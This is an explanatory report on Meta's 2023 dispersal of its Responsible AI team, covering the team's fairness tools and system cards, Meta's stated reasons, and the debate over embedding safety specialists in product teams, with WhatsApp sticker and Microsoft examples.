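# Meta's 2023 breakup of its Responsible AI team and the case for embedding

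## Meta's Responsible AI team before November 2023

In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI (RAI) team, a cross-disciplinary group that studied and tried to reduce harms from the company's AI systems. Most members moved to the Generative AI product group, which builds systems that produce text and images. Others moved to AI Infrastructure, which builds the systems and tools Meta uses to develop and run AI.

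The RAI team was a central team, a specialist group with its own manager, staff and agenda that serves or reviews many product teams. The other common arrangement, embedding, places safety or ethics specialists inside the teams that build products, under those teams' managers. Moving from a central team to embedding changes a specialist's reporting line, the chain of managers who set their priorities, judge their work and decide their pay. It need not change anyone's launch authority, the recognised power to delay, change or stop a product release. How much Meta lost in the breakup therefore depends on how much launch authority the RAI team had to begin with, and evidence from before 2023 indicates that it had little or none.

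### From the Society and AI Lab to Responsible AI

*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, by the journalist Karen Hao (2021), gives the fullest account of the team's origin and draws on her repeated interviews with its leader for MIT Technology Review. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from their Facebook accounts. Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) was soon in the worst publicity crisis of its history. Its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI, to start a team that would examine how the company's algorithms affected society. Quiñonero had built some of the first algorithms that Facebook used to target content at users.

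He started the Society and AI Lab, or SAIL, in April 2018 with five people from different parts of the company. In 2020 SAIL merged with a team working on data privacy to form the Responsible AI team.

This history explains most of the disagreement over the team's age. VentureBeat credited the RAI team with work done in 2018, treating SAIL as the same team under an earlier name. The Daily Upside's *Meta Stamps Out its Responsible AI Team* gives 2020, the year of the merger. Other press coverage gives 2019, although Hao's account includes no founding event in that year. That date may come from the arrival of Rachad Alao, the team's engineering director, in April 2019.

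SAIL's members had hoped for more power than they got. They planned to start by writing guidelines on what product teams should and should not do. They hoped the lab would later become the company's hub for evaluating AI projects and stop those that broke the guidelines, which would effectively have given it launch authority. Former employees told Hao that it was hard to get money or support for work that did not help Facebook grow, and many of the lab's ideas were never carried out.

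Schroepfer defended having a central team. He told Hao that when an area is important, urgent and poorly defined, Facebook's best practice is to create a dedicated team for it. Product teams take on more of the work as the area matures, he said, "but the central team is still needed" to keep up with the state of the art.

### Fairness testing

Isabel Kloumann, a research scientist and one of SAIL's founding members, brought to the team an early tool for measuring bias in AI models. It became Fairness Flow, the team's best-known product. Facebook first used it on the algorithm behind its job listings. At the company's developer conference in May 2018, Kloumann said Facebook had used the tool to examine the diversity of the training data and the quality of recommendations for men, women, and people over and under 40. Quartz reported that Facebook did not say whether it had found any bias.

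An engineer gave Fairness Flow a model's predictions, the labels to check them against, the group each example belonged to (such as gender or age) and sampling weights, which correct for a sample that over-represents some cases. The tool split the data by group and measured the model's performance for each. It returned a report with the metrics, their statistical confidence and a guide to interpreting them, and it could log the metrics for continued monitoring. This description comes from Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021), which Kloumann co-wrote. The tool could also check human labellers by comparing their decisions with those of experts.

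Deciding what would count as a fair result was harder. Members of the team published their answer in *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021), which distinguishes three levels of fairness: product (whether its goals are fair to the people it affects), policy (whether the written rules are fair) and implementation (whether the models and human labellers apply the rules as intended). Fairness Flow measured fairness at the implementation level.

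Their approach to implementation starts from the cost of mistakes. Suppose a doctor must decide which patients to treat for a suspected cancer, and that missing a cancer is c times as bad as giving someone needless chemotherapy. For a patient whose probability of cancer is p, treatment carries an expected cost of 1 − p, and leaving the patient untreated carries an expected cost of c × p. The two are equal when

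p = 1 / (1 + c)

so the doctor should treat everyone above that threshold. If c is 4, the threshold is 20%. Nothing in the formula depends on how common the cancer is in the patient's group. As long as errors cost men and women the same, the same 20% is right for both, even where the cancer is rarer in men.

This puts the team at odds with a popular view in the research literature that a fair system makes errors at equal rates for every group. In Bakalar and colleagues' example with hypothetical patients, the 20% rule misses 43% of the men's cancers and 22% of the women's. They argued that equalizing those rates would make at least one group worse off and neither better off.

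For a system already in use, the analyst works backwards from the existing cut-off. If a model removes posts for bullying, for example, the analyst estimates what share of the posts scoring right around the cut-off really are bullying. If the share were 60% for one group's posts and 80% for another's (invented numbers), the model would be removing the first group's posts on weaker evidence, and someone should find out why. If the shares match, the model applies the same standard to both groups. A group that posts more bullying will still have more posts removed, which is fair under this definition.

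In Bakalar and colleagues' scheme, the RAI team could measure problems and give advice, but other people decided how to fix them. Engineers would fix a faulty model they had built, and policy staff would fix a badly drawn rule. If a product's goal was unfair, product leaders might need to rethink the product and move resources.

Product teams did not have to use Fairness Flow. Facebook described its use as "currently optional" in March 2021, left product teams to decide how to measure fairness in their own setting, and said it aimed to require comprehensive assessments over time. Hao found that no team working directly on the news feed, the ad service or other products had to test its models, and that pay incentives were still tied to engagement and growth. In July 2020, outside civil rights auditors had found Fairness Flow still in a voluntary pilot and urged Facebook to make such processes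 mandatory, VentureBeat reported. Facebook listed fairness among the expectations behind its Privacy Review, an internal check on products, but engineers could still skip the test. Instagram seems to have gone furthest. Its Equity team, a product group working on bias, put Fairness Flow results into the documentation for Instagram's models and aimed to cover all of them by the end of 2022.

Two outside researchers criticised Fairness Flow. Os Keyes of the University of Washington told VentureBeat that it was "a very standard process" and that it assumed a single version of the truth, regardless of what labellers in Dubai or Kosovo might think accurate. Mike Cook of Queen Mary University of London worried that the tool would pass a prejudiced model if the data were prejudiced in the same way. For example, if mostly men click on advertisements for technology jobs, a model that shows those advertisements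 mostly to men looks accurate. Cook's point is a good objection to the tool on its own. Bakalar and colleagues' answer is that such questions belong to the product and policy levels. But a team that measured and advised had the least control at those levels.

### System cards

The team's other main work was explaining to the public how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show people. It did this through system cards, public documents that each explain how an AI system works. Earlier documents, called model cards, each described one model, but a social media feed relies on many models working together, so the RAI team decided, after consulting outside experts, to describe the whole system. Instagram's Equity team then launched a pilot card on how Instagram ranks its feed, which Meta introduced in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022).

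Sixteen months later the pilot had become a set of 22 cards, 14 for Facebook and 8 for Instagram, covering systems such as Facebook Feed, Reels, Marketplace and Instagram's Explore page. Staff built internal tools to analyse how much each model in a system affected the result, and engineers helped describe the models and their signals (for example, how long someone watches a video) in ordinary language. Conversations with users and outside experts shaped the presentation. Each card has an overview, the steps the system follows to select content, instructions for customising the results, and an explanation of the main prediction models. The cards cover only the ten most important models because readers found too much technical detail confusing, according to Meta's *Introducing 22 system cards that explain how AI powers experiences* (2023).

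Meta never specified who had to approve a card. The work clearly needed the cooperation of the engineers who ran each ranking system, and a product group handled the launch in the pilot. The June 2023 announcement does not mention the RAI team, so the team's role in the full set has to be inferred from its role in the prototype. Each card describes a system that is already running, so a team could publish all 22 without changing how posts are ranked.

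### Bias and misinformation

Hao's investigation appeared in March 2021, two months after rioters who had organised partly on Facebook stormed the US Capitol. She had wanted to know what the RAI team was doing about lies and hate speech on the platform. She found that the team had never made them its main focus, because the company's leaders had steered it towards AI bias, where algorithms discriminate between groups of users.

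Part of Hao's evidence is the timing. In late August 2018 Trump and other Republicans stepped up their accusations that Facebook, Google and Twitter were suppressing conservatives. On September 20 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, met Quiñonero for the first time since SAIL's creation and asked about bias in the models that moderate content. After the meeting, bias was Quiñonero's top priority, and he had more money and a bigger team. Alao told Hao that leadership had been "very, very pushy" about expanding the work. Schroepfer also expected Congress to regulate algorithmic discrimination soon, which gave the company another reason to hurry.

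Hao also found that the team had no mandate to work on the recommendation systems that spread misinformation. She asked Facebook for a full list of its other efforts on misinformation, hate speech and polarisation, and learned that no other team had one either. When she raised this with Quiñonero, he said that the job belonged to other teams and that his own could not study everything.

Facebook denied that growth or the prospect of regulation lay behind its work on bias, and a spokesperson told Hao that setting up the team had simply been "the right thing to do". The company also said that no single team handled misinformation, and that each team with the relevant expertise dealt with it in its own part of the platform. This is hard to reconcile with Schroepfer's defence of dedicated teams. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, publicly rejected the article, replying "No it doesn't"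 to Hao's claim that everything the company did flowed from Zuckerberg's desire for growth (The Next Web, 2021).

These replies weaken Hao's claim about motive more than her claim about the mandate. She based the first on timing, former employees' accounts and her own reading of the company, and an outsider cannot settle whether she was right. The claim about the mandate rests largely on what Facebook and Quiñonero told her, and neither the spokesperson nor LeCun identified a team responsible for changing recommendations to limit misinformation.

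She also described a team at Facebook that did stop launches. It worked under Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global policy, and reviewed how misinformation-detection models affected conservative users. According to a former researcher whose work went through those reviews, Kaplan's team treated a model as unfair if it affected conservatives more than liberals, and blocked its deployment until someone changed it. One blocked model was a medical-misinformation detector that had noticeably cut the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. In its later guidance for Fairness Flow, the RAI team took the opposite view, that a group that posts more misinformation should expect more flags, as in the bullying example. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any such pattern and declined to discuss the retraining of misinformation models on the record. The story of the detector comes from one unnamed person.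 If it is right, Facebook's policy staff had the authority to block these models, while the fairness specialists' guidelines were not binding.

### The team in decline

Meta also had a separate team with a similar name, Responsible Innovation, which it disbanded 14 months before the RAI team. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, set it up in 2018 to help product teams spot potential harms to society in anything the company built, whether or not it involved AI. Its two dozen or so engineers and ethics experts consulted privacy specialists, academics and users about new products and updates. According to Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, Meta disbanded the team in September 2022 while cutting costs, and said most members would move to other roles but not all were guaranteed a job.

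In October 2023, Business Insider reported that the RAI team had grown from about 30 people to nearly 40, then shrunk to an estimated 25, with little autonomy. Pattnaik (2023), in *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, repeated the last two figures and described a turn towards compliance. One person told Business Insider that the work had become "trying to make sure we don't break any laws or get sued again".

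The team shrank from nearly 40 people to 25, a cut of a little over a third that left it about five people smaller than the original 30. However, The Daily Upside wrote that the headcount had halved, and CoinGeek wrote that Meta had cut the team by half early in the year.

Jerome Pesenti thought the turn towards compliance was reasonable, Business Insider reported. Pesenti had led Meta's AI organisation until the June 2022 decentralisation, which put the RAI team under a group called Social Impact, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. His view has some merit. The US housing department had accused Facebook of showing housing advertisements according to inferred traits such as race, and Meta later reached a settlement with the Justice Department. As part of the settlement, Meta built a system that compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the audience the advertiser selected,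 by age, gender and estimated race, and adjusts delivery when the two differ widely. Meta (2023) described the system in a January update that Esteban Arcaute, the director of Responsible AI, signed with three colleagues. Fairness Flow had been optional for years, whereas Meta had agreed with the government to build this system. But a team working from legal obligations has little guidance on problems the law doesn't cover, and no comparable settlement required Meta to change how its recommendations spread misinformation.

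## The November 2023 breakup and the reasons Meta gave

### A weekend of reports

The breakup became public on November 18, 2023, when Kalley Huang and Sylvia Varnham O'Regan of The Information, a subscription technology news site, published "Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team". They had seen an internal Meta post and reported that most of the team would move to Generative AI and others to AI Infrastructure. IANS's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus on generative AI* quotes their story, which described the changes as "part of a wider reshuffle of the AI teams" that Meta had announced internally.

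Huang and Varnham O'Regan had a comment from Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesperson, but other outlets at first had nothing else from the company. The Verge's *Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team* (2023) took both the news and Carvill's words from The Information because Meta had not answered The Verge's questions by press time. The first Reuters version, by Gursimran Kaur, was out by 2:09 p.m. Eastern time and also relied on The Information alone. By 5:15 p.m., Meta had confirmed the breakup in an emailed statement, and the agency had rewritten the story as *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups* (2023). A spokesperson also confirmed the breakup to CNBC, whose story Newsio republished as *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team*. The Verge added a statement from Nisha Deo of Meta to its article a week later, on November 25.

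Reuters changed both the headline and the text of its story after Meta emailed. In Kaur's earlier version, Meta was "breaking up" the team while diverting more resources to generative AI, an explanation that came from The Information's reporting. The later version used Meta's explanation, that it was "dispersing" the members to other groups where they would keep working to prevent harms from AI, and omitted the line about resources. Both versions describe the same transfers.

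The news also competed for attention with OpenAI, whose board had removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on the Friday. The struggle over his return filled the weekend's headlines. Little evidence supports the suspicion behind The Daily Upside's joke that Meta had acted while everyone was looking at OpenAI. The Information chose when to publish the story, and nobody has reported the date of Meta's internal post.

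### Where the staff went

Meta had formed Generative AI, the newer of the two groups, only that February. The reports describe transfers, and the layoffs they mention came earlier in the year. If the team still had the 25 people Business Insider estimated in October, "most" means that at least 13 moved to Generative AI and at most 12 to AI Infrastructure.

Nobody has published a more exact count, the full text of the internal post, the new managers' names, or whether the specialists gained launch authority in their new groups. These details would show what kind of embedding Meta had in mind. A specialist who reports to a head of safety inside Generative AI is in a different position from one who reports to a product manager with a launch date to meet, and the published facts fit either arrangement. O'Donnell (2023), in *Meta sheds dedicated Responsible AI team in human resources re-shuffle*,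 asked whether the former members would keep their old remit in their new jobs.

Meta said in an emailed statement that the former members would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use". Reuters applied this promise to the majority going to Generative AI, while CNBC applied it to everyone who had left the team. Either way, the promise was modest. The staff would "support" company-wide work that someone else might lead, and Meta did not explain who would decide which efforts were relevant or how much of a person's week they could take up. Company-wide work had been the team's main job before the breakup, but now it would have to fit around whatever a product or infrastructure manager wanted done.

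### What Meta said the move was for

Meta's spokespeople gave three reasons in public, each in a sentence or less.

Carvill gave scale as the reason for the breakup. He said that Meta was still investing in safe and responsible AI and that "these changes will allow us to better scale to meet our future needs". Reuters attributed these words to an unnamed spokesperson, and The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* identified the speaker as Carvill. He did not specify what would scale. Because the phrase directly follows a clause about safe development, it could mean Meta's safety work. That reading is reasonable, since a team of 25 cannot follow every new generative product at a company of Meta's size, whereas specialists inside the product group can teach its engineers to do some of the checking. The Decoder printed only the second half of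 Carvill's sentence, which on its own could just as well be about building more products. Reassigning the same people also does not by itself add capacity. For safety work to grow, the receiving groups would have had to hire or train more people to do it, and none of the November statements committed to this.

Another reason Meta gave was that it wanted to bring the staff "closer to the development of core products and technologies". That wording comes from Reuters, which was paraphrasing the emailed statement. Mashable's *Meta shutters its Responsible AI team* (2023) then put almost the same words in quotation marks, as if the spokesperson had written them. No outlet seems to have printed Meta's own wording, so the phrase is good evidence of what Meta meant but poor evidence of its exact words.

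Of Meta's three reasons, closeness comes nearest to an argument for embedding. The Verge recalled an earlier Business Insider report that the RAI team's initiatives went through long negotiations with stakeholders before anyone could carry them out. Specialists who work beside a product's engineers might hear of a problem sooner and have fewer people to persuade. Meta's statement, as Reuters summarised it, did not make that argument, but it did say that the staff would keep working on harms, so it is fair to read closeness as a reason about safety as well as products.

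It is less clear which core products Meta meant. The RAI team's best-known work was on the systems that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram, and neither Generative AI nor AI Infrastructure was the product group for those feeds. Staff who went to Generative AI would be closer to the Meta AI chatbot and the Llama language models, and probably further from the feeds that most of Meta's users saw every day. It is harder to say which products staff in AI Infrastructure would be closer to, since its tools served AI systems across the company.

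In the later statement to The Verge, Deo said the move would help the development of AI features, which is a reason about product output. Safety specialists can help build a feature, for example by finding faults before launch, when they are easy to fix. But a manager could give the same reason for moving engineers with no safety duties.

Meta did not claim in any of these statements that the central team had done its job badly, or point to a harm that had been missed because the specialists worked too far from the engineers. Its safety argument for the move may have been sound, but the company offered no evidence with which to check it.

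### Bosworth's argument of June 2022

Meta (2022) had published a fuller version of this thinking 17 months earlier in *Building with AI across all of Meta*, a post by chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth. The post announced the breakup of the company's central AI organisation. Bosworth credited the plan to Pesenti, the organisation's departing head.

Bosworth wrote that centralisation "gave us leverage in some areas" but made it "a challenge to integrate as deeply as we would hope". He used "leverage" to mean roughly that a central group can develop a technique once and offer it to every product. Integration is the work of putting that technique into each product. If a central laboratory invents a better way to recommend videos, for example, Instagram's engineers still have to train the model on their own data, make it fast enough for their servers and keep it running as the app changes.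 Instagram may never use the invention if nobody there is responsible for that work. Bosworth called this work "the last mile", and thought centralised approaches reached their limits when it was too much for the product teams to do.

Bosworth's remedy was to give product groups ownership of the AI systems they used, on the condition that they put money and people into advancing the technology as well as maintaining what they already had. A new central leadership team under Joelle Pineau, one of the heads of Meta's research laboratory, would evaluate the company's overall progress in AI. When Meta dispersed its responsible AI specialists in November 2023, it announced no comparable body to evaluate responsible AI work, only the promise about "cross-Meta efforts".

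The reorganization was meant to spread AI through the company. Bosworth expected the new structure to speed up the adoption of new technology. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) gave the same explanation and added that Google and Microsoft also wanted AI used widely rather than confined to research units. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* described the change as part of a longer trend in which a central team helps a company share lessons and set standards while a technology is new, and business units learn to manage it themselves as it matures. According to Wall Street Journal figures cited in that article, only 37% of large AI companies still had a central AI group by 2019.

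This is a persuasive account of how a recommendation model gets into a product, because the product group wants the model. Better recommendations keep people watching, so the group has good reason to do the remaining work itself. A fairness test, by contrast, can delay a launch or reveal a fault that is expensive to fix, and Meta's product teams had been free to skip Fairness Flow for years. Bosworth was not writing about safety, so he did not need to address this difference. Anyone who extends his argument to safety work must also assume that product groups will want that work, or that someone will make them do it.

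He also did not apply the argument to the RAI team. The recommendations, advertising and commerce teams went to the product engineering group, as did the AI teams that worked on protecting users. Meta was therefore already placing some protective work beside product development in 2022. The augmented-reality team and the research laboratory joined Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets, and the laboratory's mission did not change. The RAI team went to Social Impact, which made tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platforms. If the team's work needed to be close to core products, June 2022 was the obvious time to move it there.

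Bosworth gave no reason for placing the team in Social Impact. He may have wanted some distance between the team and the products it assessed, or Social Impact may have been the best fit available. The November 2023 move reversed that decision. Bosworth's post shows that Meta's leaders already believed in moving AI specialists into product groups before the generative AI boom, but not that they had long planned to do the same with this team.

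### Generative AI and the "year of efficiency"

Generative AI became more important between the two reorganisations. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, a few weeks after Meta had laid off 11,000 employees, and Fortune (2023) described how companies, including some outside the technology industry, then rushed to adopt similar tools. Meta formed its Generative AI group in February 2023 and released the first Llama model the same month. In October 2023 it began giving all its advertisers tools that generate image backgrounds and reword their text. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* noted that on November 16, two days before the breakup became public, Meta showed new tools for editing images by text instruction and for generating video.

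On the October 2023 earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that "AI will be our biggest investment area in 2024", both in engineering and in computing. PYMNTS's *Meta Reassigns Responsible AI Team to New Duties* reported that this meant hiring for AI roles while giving some projects outside AI a lower priority. A group growing this fast needed experienced AI staff, and the RAI team had them. Reassigning them fits The Information's explanation that Meta was diverting resources to generative AI, Deo's remark about features, and a wish to have safety specialists where the newest risks were. Where the staff went doesn't show which of these motives Meta had, and it may have had more than one.

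Meta was also under pressure to cut costs. Zuckerberg had called 2023 the company's "year of efficiency" on an earnings call in February, and by November the efficiency drive had led to layoffs, team mergers and staff reassignments across the company. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that the breakup might be part of the same effort: "It's streamlining and refocusing on core products." Lai was inferring this from outside the company, and Meta did not respond to TechTarget's request for comment. Meta did not mention saving money in any of the three reasons it gave.

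The efficiency drive makes the breakup look less unusual. Meta was rearranging many teams that year, most of which had nothing to do with safety, so rearranging this one is weak evidence of hostility to the team's work. The reorganisations also continued after 2023. Zuckerberg vowed to make efficiency a permanent part of how Meta operated, and in October 2024 Fortune (2024) reported at least the third set of small layoffs that year, mostly at Instagram, Facebook and Reality Labs.

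## The case for and against moving safety staff into product teams

Meta never explained how working closer to products would make those products safer. A supporter of embedding could argue that it works in four steps: specialists learn of a design earlier, they learn what the engineers can and cannot change, the engineers begin to trust them, and the team builds their fixes before launch. Working beside the engineers helps most with the early steps. Whether the team builds the fixes depends on who decides how it spends its time, which under embedding is usually the product manager.

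### The steps and where they can fail

A design costs least to change while it is still a plan, and an embedded specialist can hear of a risky feature at the planning meeting instead of a week before release. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Some had argued to their own employers that preventing a problem costs much less than repairing it after it has hurt users and the company's reputation.

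Embedding helps only if the specialist still has time for safety work. Someone who can test a model for bias can usually help build the next feature too, so a manager who is short of engineers may assign them to it. Michael Bennett, responsible AI lead at Northeastern University, told TechTarget that Meta might have wanted the team to contribute more to revenue. He also suggested, more favourably, that the staff might continue their responsible AI work elsewhere in the company. Both could be true at first, but if feature work then filled the specialists' weeks, they would hear of problems early and have no time to investigate them.

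Kashyap Kompella, chief executive of the analyst firm RPA2AI Research, saw "some logic" in moving ethics staff closer to engineers, because each side would better understand the other's goals, methods and constraints. This is probably the strongest part of the case for embedding. A specialist who knows that no team will release a fix that doubles a chatbot's response time can look for a faster one. But the specialists' expertise may suffer. Members of a central team can check each other's tests and reuse what they learned on the last product, while a lone specialist in a product team has to arrange that help or do without it.

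Daily contact builds trust more easily than occasional reviews do. This matters because Rakova and colleagues' interviewees could often get an ethical problem addressed only if they had close relationships with the right people. But closeness can also make a specialist less willing to object. It is hard to hold up a launch that your colleagues have worked on for a year, and harder if the manager who wants the launch also writes your performance review. Practitioners embedded in product teams told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to express their work in standard business measures such as clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave). Removing a stereotype from an image generator may not change any of these.

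Even a trusted specialist with a workable fix needs the product manager to make time for it. Alan Pelz-Sharpe, an analyst at Deep Analysis, doubted that companies would do this unprompted. Without strong policing, he told TechTarget, "the rush to profit will always win out", because making AI systems truly safe takes more time and money than makes business sense. "Always" is too strong, since companies do fix faults that would embarrass them. His argument is more convincing for harms to people who bring in little revenue. It also applies to central teams, which can't make a reluctant manager spend money unless they have authority over launches.

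A specialist who loses an argument inside the product team needs someone outside it to appeal to. Kompella advises his clients to have both ethics staff who work with engineers during development and a separate governance layer that oversees risk, legal and compliance matters. People in that layer could hear an appeal without a launch date of their own to meet. They could also look for risks that span several products, which a single product team has little reason to do.

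Bennett thought Meta might be anticipating regulation instead. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety a few weeks earlier, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, so Meta might have expected legal compliance to soon matter more than advice from an internal ethics team. Even then, someone has to turn a law into tests, and it would be wasteful for every product team to do that separately.

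A formal route for appeals can also fail in practice. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told US senators in written answers that company lawyers reviewed all research on sensitive subjects such as child harm, ruled out some studies as too risky, and limited who inside the company could see the findings. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, the same controls could silence a central team as easily as an embedded specialist.

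Bennett, Kompella and Pelz-Sharpe commented from outside Meta. People discussing the breakup often quote criticism by David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, but he made it before the breakup, so he was not judging the move.

### An illustration: WhatsApp's AI stickers

On November 2, 2023, sixteen days before the breakup became public, the Guardian reported on a WhatsApp feature that generates stickers from typed prompts. According to Arab News' *WhatsApp's sticker creator generates image of armed child for prompts including 'Palestine'* (2023), prompts such as "Muslim boy Palestinian" returned boys with guns. "Israeli boy" returned children playing football and reading, and even "Israel army" returned soldiers smiling and praying. Meta employees had reported the problem internally. Meta spokesperson Kevin McAlister said the company was addressing it and had warned at launch that the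 models could produce inappropriate results.

Meta still had its central RAI team at the time, and nobody has reported whether that team tested the stickers. The comparison below therefore illustrates how each arrangement might handle such a fault, not what Meta did.

*Text-to-Sticker* (Sinha, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a sticker generator built in Meta's Generative AI group, but doesn't identify it as the exact version in WhatsApp. A small language model can first add detail to a short prompt, so that "love" might become "a wide-eyed puppy holding a heart". An image model based on Emu, Meta's general image generator, then draws the result. The rewriting makes the stickers more varied, but it also adds details the user didn't ask for. In a system like this, an unrequested rifle could come from the rewriting or from the image model's training pictures.

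Suppose that a specialist had joined the sticker team at the planning stage. On hearing about the rewriting, they might test the same prompt with different nationalities ("Israeli boy", "Palestinian boy", "Brazilian boy") and count the weapons. If 2% of the stickers for one nationality contained a gun (an invented figure), the chance of seeing none in n stickers would be

0.98ⁿ

which is 82% for ten stickers and under 2% for 200. A quick look would probably miss the fault. A reliable test would need a couple of hundred stickers for each nationality and someone to check them, so the specialist would have to get time in the schedule.

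The team's ordinary quality tests might not catch a harmful sticker. Sinha and colleagues had people check whether each sticker matched its prompt in subject, quantity, face and emotion, action, and body parts, and a well-drawn Palestinian boy with a rifle could pass all five checks.

Working with the engineers would also help the specialist choose a fix. Blocking the word "Palestinian" would be quick, but it would shut Palestinians out of the feature. Hyperallergic's *Meta's AI Sticker Generator Proves We Can't Be Trusted* reported that Meta did block some words, but users still got offensive stickers. Word filters are better suited to people who ask for something offensive, such as the child soldiers that The Decoder's *The Internet is already having "fun" with Meta's generative AI stickers* found circulating within days of the beta release. For a gun that nobody asked for, the team could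 change the instructions for rewriting prompts about people, or check each finished picture for weapons. Checking would slow down a feature that produces stickers almost instantly, so the specialist would need to know how much delay the team could accept. The fix could be ready for launch if the product manager agreed, but if the manager preferred to launch and wait for complaints, people outside the team might never learn of the warning.

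A central team would probably hear of the stickers later, perhaps when the product team asked for a review. It could run a ready-made set of nationality tests on every Meta product that generates pictures of people. It would also have the resources to test from many countries, which may matter. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), an outside study that tested Emu through WhatsApp, found a Pakistani flag in 86% of the pictures of politicians requested from a Pakistani phone number. The result suggests the system may use information about the user, in which case a team testing only from California would miss some faults.

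The central team could also more easily connect faults in different products. According to Arab News, Instagram users had recently reported that the app's translation tool turned an Arabic phrase of praise into "Palestinian terrorist", and Meta apologised for what it called a "glitch". The two faults may have had different causes, but anyone responsible for both products would have had good reason to check Meta's other systems for the same association. Specialists in separate teams might each have fixed their own product without looking further.

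Central testing can miss faults that a product team adds later. Meta had tested its general model, Emu, for bias. *Emu* (2023) describes a balanced dataset, dedicated tests for bias and other risks, and "multiple hours of redteaming", in which testers try to provoke bad outputs. Sinha and colleagues then trained a version of Emu on 21 million sticker-like images to make their sticker generator. They had collected the images through hashtags and filtered out those that matched their captions poorly or contained too much text. This kind of training can introduce stereotypes that were not in the original model, so someone has to test the finished product too.

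Either the embedded specialist or the central team could have held the stickers back if they had authority over the launch. Without that authority, the specialist would have been more likely to persuade the sticker team in time, and the central team more likely to spot a wider pattern.

### What studies of practitioners have found

Interviews suggest that the conflict with product schedules is common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 mentioned that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. In many, practitioners had to keep to timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams, and some had time only for superficial bias tests.

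This supports Pelz-Sharpe's worry more than it counts against embedding. The review does not compare embedded staff with central teams. Many of the studies it covers describe dedicated responsible AI teams as badly understaffed, so low priority seems to be a problem under both arrangements.

The review gives clearer reasons to worry about scattered expertise. Deng and colleagues found more than 120 papers in which even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the training to do it well. Some practitioners tried to remove sex bias by deleting the sex column from the data, which does not work if other columns reveal a person's sex. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant. An embedded specialist therefore cannot hand testing over to engineers after a short course. Mentoring and internal communities of practice can help people learn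 on the job, and could also keep specialists in different product teams in touch.

Neither work treats embedding as sufficient. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said it helped to have roles embedded in product groups, ways to escalate problems to management, internal review boards, and processes that held teams to their commitments. At a later workshop, 13 groups discussed a fictional AI company, and several wanted AI systems to be subject to a veto that nobody could overrule. Deng and colleagues recommended building responsible AI checks into product reviews and launch decisions, backed by dedicated staff, explicit authority to make decisions, and escalation routes. They also noted that review boards are still rare and often lack clear authority. Together, these measures resemble Kompella's hybrid, but Meta announced only the embedded half.

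Interviews are good evidence of what gets in practitioners' way, but they cannot show whether products would have harmed fewer people under a different arrangement. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people in late 2019, 21 of them from the United States, and found some of them through other interviewees' recommendations. People who do this work may also overestimate how much difference more support would make. To measure outcomes, researchers would have to follow similar products under different arrangements and count the faults that reached users. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the studies did not focus on generative AI, the technology that most of Meta's specialists moved to.

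### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft had made a similar move a year before Meta. Its ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that a reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and that most of the others moved elsewhere in the company. Platformer, which published the article, obtained a recording of the meeting where a manager explained the change.

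The manager, corporate vice president John Montgomery, said that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He told the staff that the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of the work moving into individual product teams. The remaining members struggled to carry out their plans. About five months later, on March 6, 2023, Montgomery told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

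The Microsoft team had already shown that specialists can catch a problem before release and still not decide how the company responds. It tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures with OpenAI's technology, and found that a prompt with an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in its test countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes.

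Microsoft kept a central Office of Responsible AI to write rules, and it told Fortune (2023) that "hundreds" of employees worked on AI ethics across the company. This structure resembles Kompella's hybrid, but a former member of the ethics and society team told Platformer that product staff would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them, and that the team's job had been to show them how. Embedded specialists could have taken over that job, but Platformer did not follow the people who moved in October, so its account does not show whether they did.

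The case is therefore weak evidence about how well embedding works, but better evidence about whether promises made during a reorganisation last. The smaller team that Montgomery said would continue lasted only five months. Meta's specialists may have kept their safety duties for longer, but a statement from the week of the move cannot show whether they did.

### Signs that embedding is working

A simple check is whether the specialists are still doing safety work a year after the move. Public job titles and research papers are rough evidence of this, although job titles can stay the same while the work changes. Some people will leave for ordinary reasons, so it also matters whether the company replaces them with specialists.

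The company could also name who has launch authority and whom that person reports to, and disclose how often that person has delayed a release and how often someone overruled them. A veto that nobody has used is hard to interpret, because the products may have been safe or the holder may have thought it unwise to use it.

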